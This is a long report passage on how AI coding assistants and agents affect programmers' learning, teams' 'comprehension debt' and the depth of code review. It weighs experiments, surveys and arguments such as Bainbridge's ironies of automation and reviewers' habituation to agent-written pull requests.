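A programmer can learn more by writing code than by receiving it. Suppose she writes the ticket agency's payment service alone. When the bank doesn't reply, she has to choose between cancelling the order and charging again, and comparing the two makes her realise that the customer may already have paid. She decides to charge again after five seconds. On the bank's trial system, the customer unexpectedly pays twice. To fix the code, she has to find out which of her beliefs about the bank was false, and so discovers the 60-second delay. If an agent had written the 70-second wait at the first attempt, she would have read a correct line without learning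 any of this.

There is some evidence for this account. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and solved them on their own. The Decoder reports that this group met significantly more errors specific to Trio. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants also believed that their own programming mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted errors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more generally that people learn partly through the effort a task takes, so they learn less when an assistant takes over that effort. But none of these experiments separated choosing, making mistakes and repairing them, so we don't know which matters most. Researchers could find out by giving some people a correct program to read and others a faulty version to repair.

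People's intentions probably matter too. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and others, unrelated to programming, in which people who relied on an outside aid did a task better but remembered less about it. When people knew a memory test was coming, the loss almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. Oertel and colleagues deliberately kept their test secret, and Balepur and colleagues didn't mention theirs in advance. A programmer who expects to maintain the code for years might pay more attention than their participants did.

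### Larger codebases and weaker results

Two experiments used code that participants had not written, which is closer to most programmers' work. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports website with 3,818 lines of code. The students added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into their code editor. With Copilot, they finished the first part in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 7.27 out of 15 on comprehension with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

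All the participants used Copilot second, when they already knew the website. Practice may therefore explain some of the gain in speed and may also have hidden a loss of comprehension. Fatigue would have had the opposite effect.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used a larger codebase, an online shop of about 250 files. The researchers asked 21 students to add user registration to the shop, with or without ChatGPT. Average comprehension was 59 percent with ChatGPT and 62 percent without it, and the researchers found no major difference. But with so few students, the margin of error on that three-point gap is more than 20 points either way, by a rough calculation from the published spread of scores. The result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin measured.

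Alakmeh and colleagues then sorted the students by how they worked. Eight were "AI-steered", meaning they depended on AI to understand the code or plan the change, and they averaged 36 percent on comprehension. Ten others understood the code and planned the change themselves but tended to need help carrying it out, and they averaged 76 percent. The remaining three needed no help and averaged 73 percent.

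The difference in understanding between the groups may mainly reflect who could understand such a system in the first place, rather than an effect of relying on AI. Three of the eight students in the first group had no access to AI during the task, and the researchers had used the comprehension results to help sort people into groups. The task results are more informative, because the AI-steered students' success with AI did not predict what they could do alone. Four of the five who had ChatGPT completed the registration feature, but none of them completed a similar login feature without it.

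All of these tasks were small. Even the 250-file shop is tiny compared with the codebases of large companies, and nobody worked on it for more than two and a half hours. In four of the six experiments on AI help described so far, all the participants were students, and the longest delay before a test was two days. None of the experiments measured how well professionals understand a large system after months of delegating changes to agents. A small loss of understanding with each change might add up over that time, or people might recover it as they return to the same code.

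The AI in these experiments was also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, for example, and most of the experiments used chatbots or editor assistants that left some of the work to people. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so its users have fewer to fix and may therefore learn less. It might also write code that is easier to understand.

### Using AI and still understanding the code

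Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone in the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant, with very different results:

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 min |
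| Began with some of the work, then handed it over | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to debug or check their code | 24% | 31 min |

People in the first row let the AI write their code and did very well, so writing it by hand isn't the only way to learn. Those in the last row left the debugging to the AI, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest. This fits the idea that people learn a lot from fixing their own mistakes.

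But dividing about 26 people among six patterns leaves only about four in each. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned whether people had AI, but not how they used it. The people who asked good questions may have been better programmers from the start.

The other experiments have the same problem, though their results point in a similar direction. In Qiao and colleagues' study, students with higher comprehension scores went back to look at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions, while those who accepted them by sending the next prompt averaged 62 percent. The file-by-file group had also done better on a quiz about web programming before the experiment began.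 Even so, they scored lower than the average chatbot user, who had written more of the code.

How people phrase their requests may also matter. In experiments by Balepur and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues, people who copied the task description into their prompts tended to understand the result less well than those who put the request in their own words. To rephrase a task, a person has to decide what it requires, a choice that delegation otherwise removes.

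People who question an AI about its code also depend on the quality of its explanations. Qiao and colleagues reviewed 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that these explanations were often inaccurate or unclear, and that novices struggled to ask for what they needed. Newer models probably explain code better, but readers may not learn from even a clear explanation.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested this with 20 students, who read short Java programs with or without help from Google's Gemini and then answered questions without it. The AI didn't measurably improve their scores, but most scores were already close to the maximum. While reading, the students also had to press a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. They responded 11 percent more slowly when they had AI, a sign that they were working harder, although they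 didn't report more effort. Some skimmed the code or read the AI's explanation instead of the code.

AI explanations can help people understand code when a tool is designed to show them. Yan and others (2024) developed Ivie, which displays short explanations beside newly generated code, and found that people understood the code better with it. Ordinary coding assistants can also explain code, but people who want to finish a task may not ask them to. Ten of the 15 students in Qiao and colleagues' experiment said that Copilot had not helped them understand the website, and several had used it only to produce code.

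A tool that makes people stop and think may also be unpopular. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, but both groups said they would prefer the agent for new tasks. One student who had used the chatbot saw its value for learning, but asked what the point was "when the AI can build it out for you".

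## Comprehension debt in teams

Comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, is the gap between how well a team understands its software and how well it needs to understand it to do its work. A programmer who doesn't understand some code can often ask a colleague who does, so gaps in one person's knowledge matter most to a team when nobody else can fill them.

At the ticket agency, it may be enough for one programmer to know that the bank's slow list is the reason for the 70-second wait. If that programmer leaves, the team takes on comprehension debt even though the code hasn't changed. The team would also take on debt if the agency decided to add a second bank and nobody knew which parts of the payment service depended on the first.

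### Competing definitions

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits Jason Gorman with introducing the term "comprehension debt". The term "cognitive debt" spread among programmers after a February 2026 blog post by Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada. A week later, Storey defined it as the gap that builds up when a system's structure keeps changing and the team's shared understanding falls behind. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), an article for ACM Queue, she instead describes it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time.

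*Comprehension Debt* (2026), by the engineer Addy Osmani, compares how much code exists with how much of it "any human being genuinely understands". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), by Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues including Storey, compares the understanding available to a person or team with what they need for current or future work.

Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-line script to move the agency's old orders into a new database. The agency runs it once, checks the result and deletes it without anyone ever reading it. The script is 2,000 lines of debt under Osmani's definition for as long as it exists, but there may be almost no debt under the definition by Tavantzis and colleagues, because the team's work never requires anyone to know how the script works. The term "erosion" doesn't fit a team that never understood its agents' code, because the team has no understanding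 of that code to lose.

Critics often point out that nobody has ever understood all of a large system. This is a good objection to Osmani's definition, under which almost every large software company would have been deep in debt decades before AI. Storey agrees with the critics, citing a 1988 field study, and requires only that a team share enough understanding to change its system safely. This report uses the definition by Tavantzis and colleagues, which also avoids the objection. Its drawback is that nobody knows exactly what future work will require.

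### Telling it apart from other problems

Storey's triple debt model separates comprehension debt from technical debt and intent debt. Technical debt is the extra future work caused by shortcuts in the code, such as copying the same calculation into six places. Intent debt is a lack of records of a system's goals, constraints and reasons, which documents like ADR 14 reduce.

Comprehension debt also differs from the loss of personal skill. A programmer who can no longer debug without AI will have the same trouble in the next job. Comprehension debt concerns a particular system, so even an excellent debugger who joins the agency tomorrow will know nothing yet about its payment service. Nor is comprehension debt the same as legacy code, which is old code that a company still depends on. Legacy code may have a maintainer who knows it well, and code that an agent wrote this morning may already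 be in comprehension debt.

Three cases show how the debts can vary separately:

| Case | Technical debt | Intent debt | Comprehension debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code that nobody has read | Low | High, unless someone recorded the reasons | High, if the team will have to change it |
| Messy code that everyone on the team knows | High | Could be either | Low |
| A well-documented system whose team has left | Could be either | Low | High, until a new team learns it |

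The comprehension debt in the first case may be easy to reduce, because code with low technical debt is easier to learn, but the team still has to learn it.

If the team in the second case has written nothing down, it resembles an example in *The Missing Stop Sign* (Storey, 2026). Some Irish crossroads had no stop sign, but the locals knew who had right of way, so this was fine until a driver arrived from out of town. A startup can work like this for years if newcomers are rare. But every new session with a coding agent starts without the team's unwritten knowledge, like the driver from out of town, so the missing records start to cause problems even while the people on the team understand everything.

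The third case shows that records aren't enough. Storey compares such a system to an unfamiliar junction with so many signs that a driver misses the important one. The new team has to find the right document, connect it with others and practice changing the system.

### How the debt grows

The numbers in this example are invented. The ticket agency has 100,000 lines of code, and the team must understand 60 percent of them to do its work. Each week the team absorbs 1,600 lines by writing, reviewing or rereading code, and forgets 2 percent of what it knows. It currently understands 80,000 lines, so it forgets as much each week as it learns. Then agents start adding 5,000 lines a week.

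| Weeks with agents | Lines in the codebase | Lines the team needs to understand | Lines it understands | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | none |
| 7 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 80,000 | 1,000 |
| 26 | 230,000 | 138,000 | 80,000 | 58,000 |
| 52 | 360,000 | 216,000 | 80,000 | 136,000 |

If people had added 500 lines a week by hand, the team would still have gone into comprehension debt, but only after about 67 weeks. This fits Storey's view that the problem is old and AI has made it grow faster.

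Forgetting limits how much the team can know. Once it knows 80,000 lines, it forgets 1,600 a week, which is as many as it can learn. If the agency banned agents after 26 weeks, the debt would stop growing but stay at 58,000 lines. To reduce the debt, the team could hire people or find a faster way to learn. It could also cut the amount it needs to know, by deleting code or by dividing the system so that people can use one part without knowing how it works inside. If the team needed to understand only a third of the 230,000 lines, the debt would disappear.

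The result depends heavily on the rate of forgetting. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, tested a standard formula from psychology, in which the share *R* that someone still remembers after *t* days depends on a memory strength *s*:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*s*)

Forgetting 2 percent a week corresponds to an *s* of about 350 days. The formula only partly matched 60 open-source developers' ratings of how well they knew a file, because developers who had edited a file repeatedly or written more of it tended to know it better. If the agency's team forgot 4 percent a week, it could never know more than 40,000 lines and would have been in comprehension debt before the agents arrived.

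Lines of code are also a crude unit, since a single line containing the number 70 can matter more than a thousand others. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes the related point that a team that delegates heavily to AI can have little comprehension debt if it tests and explains what it receives, and that one obscure but critical component can create a lot.

### A student team that got stuck

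Storey's main example comes from a course she taught in autumn 2025, in which software engineering and business students built a startup's first product in one term. She encouraged the students to use AI, and they had working products within a few weeks, faster than any class she had taught before. The fullest account is in Tech Lead Journal's interview with her, *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*.

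By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. But when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together, and they didn't know who knew which part. On another team, a student with more work experience anticipated the same problem and told the others to stop, roll back and redo some of the work.

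The story is plausible, but Storey diagnosed the problem by talking to the students, without testing them. She accepts that the code may have been messy too, and the team hadn't recorded its reasons, so it probably had all three debts. If capable programmers had studied the same code for a few days and could then change it easily, that would have suggested that the students mainly lacked understanding. The diagnosis matters because a team that blames its code might ask an agent to tidy it, which would replace code the team partly understands with code it has never seen.

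Ahmad found similar experiences in 621 diary entries by 207 students on a project course in Sweden. One student had accepted AI-generated code that worked, then struggled to understand even its simplest syntax when it needed changing. Another rewrote AI-generated code before using it, to make sure they understood it. The diaries suggest how comprehension debt builds up and how people avoid it, but Ahmad didn't measure what the students understood.

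### Professionals who hand the problem back

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software work at 12 organisations, and surveyed 80 practitioners. One interviewee said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contained 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt unable to stop.

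These people took on this debt knowingly. Osmani thinks comprehension debt usually builds up without anyone deciding to take it on, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. Both probably happen. A team that knows which code it has skipped is better off, because it knows where to be careful.

Some of the interviewees' teams had handed maintenance back to the AI. When a bug appeared in code that people couldn't understand, they asked an agent to diagnose and fix it, then ran regression tests to check that the fix hadn't broken anything that worked before. The study labels this practice "53.9% Effective", which appears to be the share of surveyed practitioners who rated it favourably on a scale from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (essential), not the share of repairs that worked. It was the lowest figure among the study's 12 practices. The highest, 83.8 percent, was for writing recurring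 project knowledge into reusable instructions for agents.

Lyu and colleagues say that handing maintenance back to agents bypasses comprehension debt without reducing it. But if agents could reliably do every repair, the team would need to understand less, and its debt would shrink. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how reliable the agents were.

Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 articles, posts and reports, mostly by practitioners. These describe slower debugging, fear of changing code, and knowledge concentrated in a few people. According to one, a fault that would take ten minutes to fix when somebody understands the system can take four hours when nobody does. Willison (2026) describes getting lost in his own projects after generating whole features from prompts without reviewing the code. But Tavantzis and colleagues found most of their sources by searching for phrases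 such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which would miss most teams that had no trouble. They give no estimate of how common the problems are, and there is none in the other field evidence.

### Debt as a sensible loan

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar objects that the word "debt" makes borrowing sound like a mistake. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and a startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may be right to put off cleaning up its code. Haldar thinks teams should weigh comprehension debt the same way.

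Suppose a team needs 10 hours to learn how a new feature works now, or 15 hours if it waits and has to reconstruct the details. Waiting saves time on average if the chance of ever needing the knowledge is less than two in three. Many prototypes would meet that condition. But the calculation leaves out mistakes made in the meantime, which could be trivial in a prototype and very serious in a payment service. It also assumes that the team will still be able to recover the knowledge later.

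Comprehension debt has no established measure, whereas people who borrow money usually know how much they owe. Asking people how well they know their system is unreliable. In *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig found that developers rated their own knowledge lower after reflecting on their system. One proposal in the collection by Tavantzis and colleagues is to check whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. The researchers warn against using such measures to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

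Haldar also argues that forgetting is often useful. Abstractions let programmers use something without thinking about its inner workings, so people should try to understand the right layer of a system for the decision they face. This is a good argument against trying to understand everything, and it explains how dividing up the agency's system would reduce its debt. But an abstraction helps only if people can trust what it hides, and Haldar accepts that most agent-written code still needs supervision.

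### Understanding on demand

A team might also leave code unread, assuming that an agent can explain it when someone needs to know. Willison thinks this is fine for simple code, such as a feature that fetches data and converts it to another format. For more important code, Willison likes to build interactive explanations with AI to understand it.

Agents are good at explaining how code works, so the approach should save a lot of time. But they can't reliably supply a reason that nobody recorded, and Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, calls these missing reasons the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce. A team that relies on explanations also needs enough understanding beforehand to know when to ask for one. Ruth's colleague asked about the thirty-second delay before approving the change, but someone who didn't know how payments work might not have thought to ask.

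In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, suggests that people need to understand a system well enough to help decide what to do next, because a project consists of many rounds of work and someone has to come up with the idea for the next one. Many people say that programmers must understand agents' code in order to check it, but Litt expects this reason to weaken as agents get better at checking their own work.

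Suppose customers complain about the ticket agency's wait. A manager who knows only that the tests pass can approve or reject an agent's proposal to shorten it. One who also knows that the agency is waiting for the bank's list might suggest letting customers leave the page and emailing their tickets later. An agent that had read ADR 14 might suggest this too, but someone would still have to judge whether customers would accept it. That requires understanding the problem and the main design, but much less knowledge of individual lines of code.

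### Explanations, quizzes and small models

Litt has an agent write an explanation of each change. The explanation gives background, then the general idea, then goes through the code in a sensible order. It ends with a quiz of five questions about the change. Litt won't send code to anyone else before passing the quiz, and applies the same rule when reviewing other people's code.

He also asks agents to build what he calls micro-worlds, small interactive models that people can experiment with. When an agent wrote a script to move his website to a new framework, he couldn't tell whether the script was correct, so he had the agent build a game-like control panel where he carried out the move one step at a time and watched the old and new sites side by side. For teams, he recommends shared spaces where people can discuss an agent's plans.

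Litt uses the explanations every day and says many coworkers find them valuable, but he reports no tests of these methods. He also says he is biased about using Notion for them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, notes that nobody has evaluated whether the learning modes in existing coding tools close the gap in understanding. The experiments with Ivie and Gemini gave mixed results on whether AI explanations help.

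*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the closest test of the quizzes. 78 novices, in three groups of 26, built a web page for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI and another used it freely. The third had to explain each piece of AI-written code in their own words before they could add it, and a second AI model rejected explanations that only restated what the code did. Everyone then had 30 minutes to repair, without AI, a fault that the experimenter had put into their program.

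Twenty of the 26 participants who had used AI freely failed to repair the code, compared with 10 of the 26 who had to explain it and 8 of those who had worked without AI. Having to explain the code increased the average building time from 48 to 65 minutes, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer with it.

The test also favoured the group that gave explanations. The standard prompt was a question about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the page keeps track of), and the fault was in one of these updates. Of those in this group who repaired it, 64 percent said they knew where to look only because they had had to explain the code. The participants also worked alone and repaired their own programs the same day, so the experiment can't show whether one programmer's explanation would help a colleague who changes the code months later.

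## Code review when reviewers understand less

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can ask the colleague who wrote it, but if an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the only person who ever studies the code. A team with comprehension debt has to rely on reviewers who know less about the system, while agents give them more to review.

### What review is for

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) draws on observations and interviews of 17 developers at Microsoft, surveys of 873 programmers and 165 managers, and 570 review comments sorted by subject. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, ranked first by 44 percent of the programmers. But only 14 percent of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors, while about twice as many suggested improvements, such as making code easier to read.

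Programmers also wanted review to spread knowledge. The reviewer learns what has changed, the author learns how the team does things, and the team gains a second person who can maintain the code. Few comments showed this happening, but people can learn a lot from reading a change without commenting on it.

Code review also establishes who is accountable for a change. According to Google's Abseil website, a change at Google needs approval from another engineer, an owner of the code and someone qualified in the programming language, though one person often fills all three roles. Randall's *Someone still has to sign it* explains that auditors want one named person responsible for a change and a different one responsible for approving it. A company doesn't meet that requirement if its agents merge code from a shared account and nobody is accountable for it.

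The developers at Microsoft said their main difficulty in reviewing was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. They thought finding defects took more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of the programmers surveyed, 91 percent said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent said people who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults.

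### Approving a change and overseeing it

A reviewer can approve a change for merging with one click, but to oversee it, the reviewer must be able to tell whether it is wrong and stop it if it is.

Suppose an agent proposes cutting the ticket agency's wait from 70 seconds to 5. Anyone can check that the tests pass and approve the change. To oversee it, a reviewer has to know that the service charges the card again when the bank's reply gets lost, see that the change makes this happen sooner, and have some idea of a better solution, such as emailing the ticket later. In *Modern Code Review*, Duerschmid reports research by Gonçalves and others (2025) that similarly describes a reviewer as having to keep in mind the existing system, the proposed change and the ideal solution at the same time.

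A reviewer doesn't have to know the bank's rule in advance. Ruth's colleague didn't know it, but knew enough to ask about the delay. A reviewer needs to know roughly what could go wrong, what evidence would rule it out and where to find that evidence. They also need time to look and the authority to refuse the change. Requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes guarantees only that one of them approves each change. Amazon reportedly introduced such a rule, but denies doing so.

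People can also oversee a change without reading its code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research by Huang and others in which experienced developers controlled agents by prompting them, approving their plans and validating their results. Before the agent wrote any code, someone at the agency could reject the plan to shorten the wait, but they would need the same knowledge about payments.

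### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether people become less careful as they review more code by agents. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in public projects on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

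| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and line comments fell by 22 percent. The rise in approval is smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, when the first half of each person's reviews is compared with the second. Between those halves, the typical time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

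In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. The rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that people approve by reflex after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that if reviewers had only learned that agents deserved more trust, they would have approved more but inspected the code as carefully as before.

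That argument is weak. A careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will write fewer comments and approve more often, so better code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers can also reasonably check a source less closely once it has proved reliable. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. The longer delay doesn't show how long anyone spent reading, because it includes time spent waiting in a queue.

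Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give agents. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied a different set of public projects and found that the developer who requested the code was the only person who examined it in 40 percent of agents' pull requests. That developer can get better code by choosing easier tasks or writing clearer requests.

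In *Does code review still matter*, Visser, a programmer, describes reading generated code diligently at first, then paying less attention as confidence in it grew. Visser still looks closely when a task seems too subtle for the model, and occasionally throws away the whole attempt. The reduced attention could be laziness, which Visser jokingly admits to, or a sensible use of time.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14 percent, by early 2026. This seems to conflict with their other finding, but both could be true if more of the agents' changes get a review and each review is less thorough.

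### What later defects would show

To decide between habituation and justified trust, researchers would have to follow approved changes for months and count the defects that people later trace back to them. If a reviewer's approved changes caused more defects as the reviewer gained experience, the extra trust would look unjustified. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, as this invented example shows:

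| Per 100 changes by an agent | Faulty | Stopped in review | Merged with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Later, with an equally careful reviewer | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Later, with a habituated reviewer | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, the reviewer stops only 40 percent of faulty changes, down from 70 percent, but the number of later defects hasn't changed because the agent submits fewer faulty changes. To detect this decline in review, researchers would have to count the faults that reviewers stopped as well as those they missed.

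The closest real data come from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests. By April 2026, pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The share reviewed by a human had fallen from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer had fallen from 39 to 21 percent. Yet the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat.

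This is mildly reassuring, but it may resemble the last row of the table. The company had also introduced AI reviewers, which covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end and may have caught problems that people no longer caught. The researchers call their quality measures coarse, and a count of reversals leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, such as one that charges a customer twice.

Other data look much worse. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a Faros AI report on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani warns that Faros sells products for this market. Neither study followed individual reviewers to see whether their later approvals caused more defects.

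A company could measure reviewers' attention more directly by planting known faults in a few pull requests and blocking those from deployment. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered a similar idea for industrial plants, but thought that deliberately making the computer fail more often would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who supervise automatic control systems in factories and aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

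1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave people to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.
2. People lose skills they don't use. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through using it and seeing the results.
3. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
4. When people do have to take over, the situation is probably unusual, so they need more skill than average.
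5. Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it.

Bainbridge added that the first automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most operator training.

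*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that her evidence is industrial and older than modern AI, so it applies to code review only by analogy. The point about attention fits code review poorly so far. A reviewer judges separate changes and can take a break between them, whereas an operator watches a dial that hardly moves. Agents' faults have also not been rare, judging by how many fixes the maintainers in METR's study rejected. The point will fit better as agents improve and faults become rarer.

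Code reviewers also face less time pressure than pilots. A pilot may have seconds to react, but a reviewer can leave a pull request until the next day, and a team can often reverse a bad change. The analogy is closer during an outage, when a programmer may have to quickly repair a system that agents have been changing for months.

Of Bainbridge's points, the one about skill applies best to code review. Most of today's reviewers learned by writing code themselves, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the people who used AI trailed the others most on debugging questions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) concludes from her work that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for. Reviewers may be worse off than plant operators, because the laws governing a chemical process stay the same, while a codebase changes with every merge. A skilled reviewer who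 stops following the changes will soon have outdated knowledge.

She also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is unclear how a person can judge which decisions to accept. Code reviewers can partly avoid this problem, because an agent may write better code than they do but lack information about the bank. They can then judge whether a change suits the business without checking every step of the code.

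Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. A software team could similarly have everyone fix some faults without an agent. This would take time every week, and the benefit might not show until the next serious outage.

### How shallow review could get worse

Bainbridge's argument is about individual skill. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues propose a wider account of how agents affect review. They sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads by practitioners, labeled their claims with a language model, and then manually developed a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

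Most influences on code review act through how deeply people review and how skilled they are at it. When reviewers have more code to get through, they skim. AI-written code often looks polished, which makes them less suspicious, and there may be nobody who remembers why it was designed that way. People who skim learn less about the codebase, so they are worse at judging the next change, and reviews can keep getting worse as a result. Scepticism counteracts this because people who expect faults read more closely and learn more.

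This is a theory of what practitioners believe, and the researchers haven't tested it. People who post about code review may have stronger views than most, some of them sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. To test the vicious circle, a company could randomly give some reviewers fewer changes to review for six months, then give everyone the same workload and see whether that group catches more planted faults than the others.

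### Reading only the risky changes

One way to reduce reviewers' work is to let them skip most of the code. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that people don't need to read every line carefully. How soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check work nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. Osmani discloses helping to build a tool that writes code.

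Osmani and two colleagues, whom Willison quotes, write that asking whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. An article from the publisher O'Reilly recommends reading every line of code that handles logins and security, moves money, sets permissions or could destroy data. For less critical tools and well-tested changes, it recommends reviewing only the design.

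This would catch the change to the ticket agency's wait, which is in the payment service. But recognising risky changes takes some of the knowledge that a team in comprehension debt lacks. At Ruth's shop, all attempts to charge the card must finish while the stock service holds the item. Suppose an agent shortens the hold from two minutes to twenty seconds. The change doesn't touch any code that moves money, so the team might not read it. But the shop waits thirty seconds before retrying a payment, so it could now sell the same item twice.

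A team can check its sorting by reading a random sample of the changes it considers safe. If it reads 50 and finds no serious faults, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 6 percent of the rest have one. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes a sample of about 300 with no serious faults. A 1 percent limit may be low enough for an internal tool but far too high for changes that affect payments.

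Reviewers also learn nothing from the changes they skip. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani accounts for this by asking how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it, as well as how much damage a failure would do. By that standard, a team might read a low-risk change closely because everyone will build on it for years.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The agents reviewed the changes without being told about the bugs. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most serious comments 71.9 percent of the time. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7 percent.

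The agent found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, and 64.2 percent of those that the projects' own reviews had missed and people discovered only after merging. The score doesn't count false alarms.

Agents did considerably worse on another 800 changes from a large company's private code, partly because more of those bugs were impossible to recognise without knowing the project. The agents also sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change. If an agent's pull request describes the 70-second wait as only a guess, an AI reviewer may accept that claim without checking it.

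The usefulness of a reviewer's comments is a poor guide to how many defects the reviewer finds. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 changes with known defects. AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful, but it found 8.1 percent of the defects. The best of the other systems found about a third of them. These systems used older or smaller models than Claude Opus 5, mostly in simple set-ups, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best reviewers of late 2026 perform.

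AI reviewers do worst where the text gives them little to check against. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for agents. Human reviewers often pointed out what was missing, untrue or out of date, while AI reviewers concentrated more on formatting, consistency and broken references. Given the same changes and the full codebase, three AI reviewers together raised only 6.9 percent of 1,912 concerns that humans had raised. This figure excludes any other good points they made. The researchers' conclusion that the task itself sets this limit is too strong, because an AI reviewer that could also search the team's discussions might do better.

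*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human reviewers. An agent can consider the full test suite, the history of every function and the documentation together, and it doesn't get tired. Both help with finding bugs. But an AI reviewer can't answer to an auditor, and it spreads knowledge only if people read what it writes.

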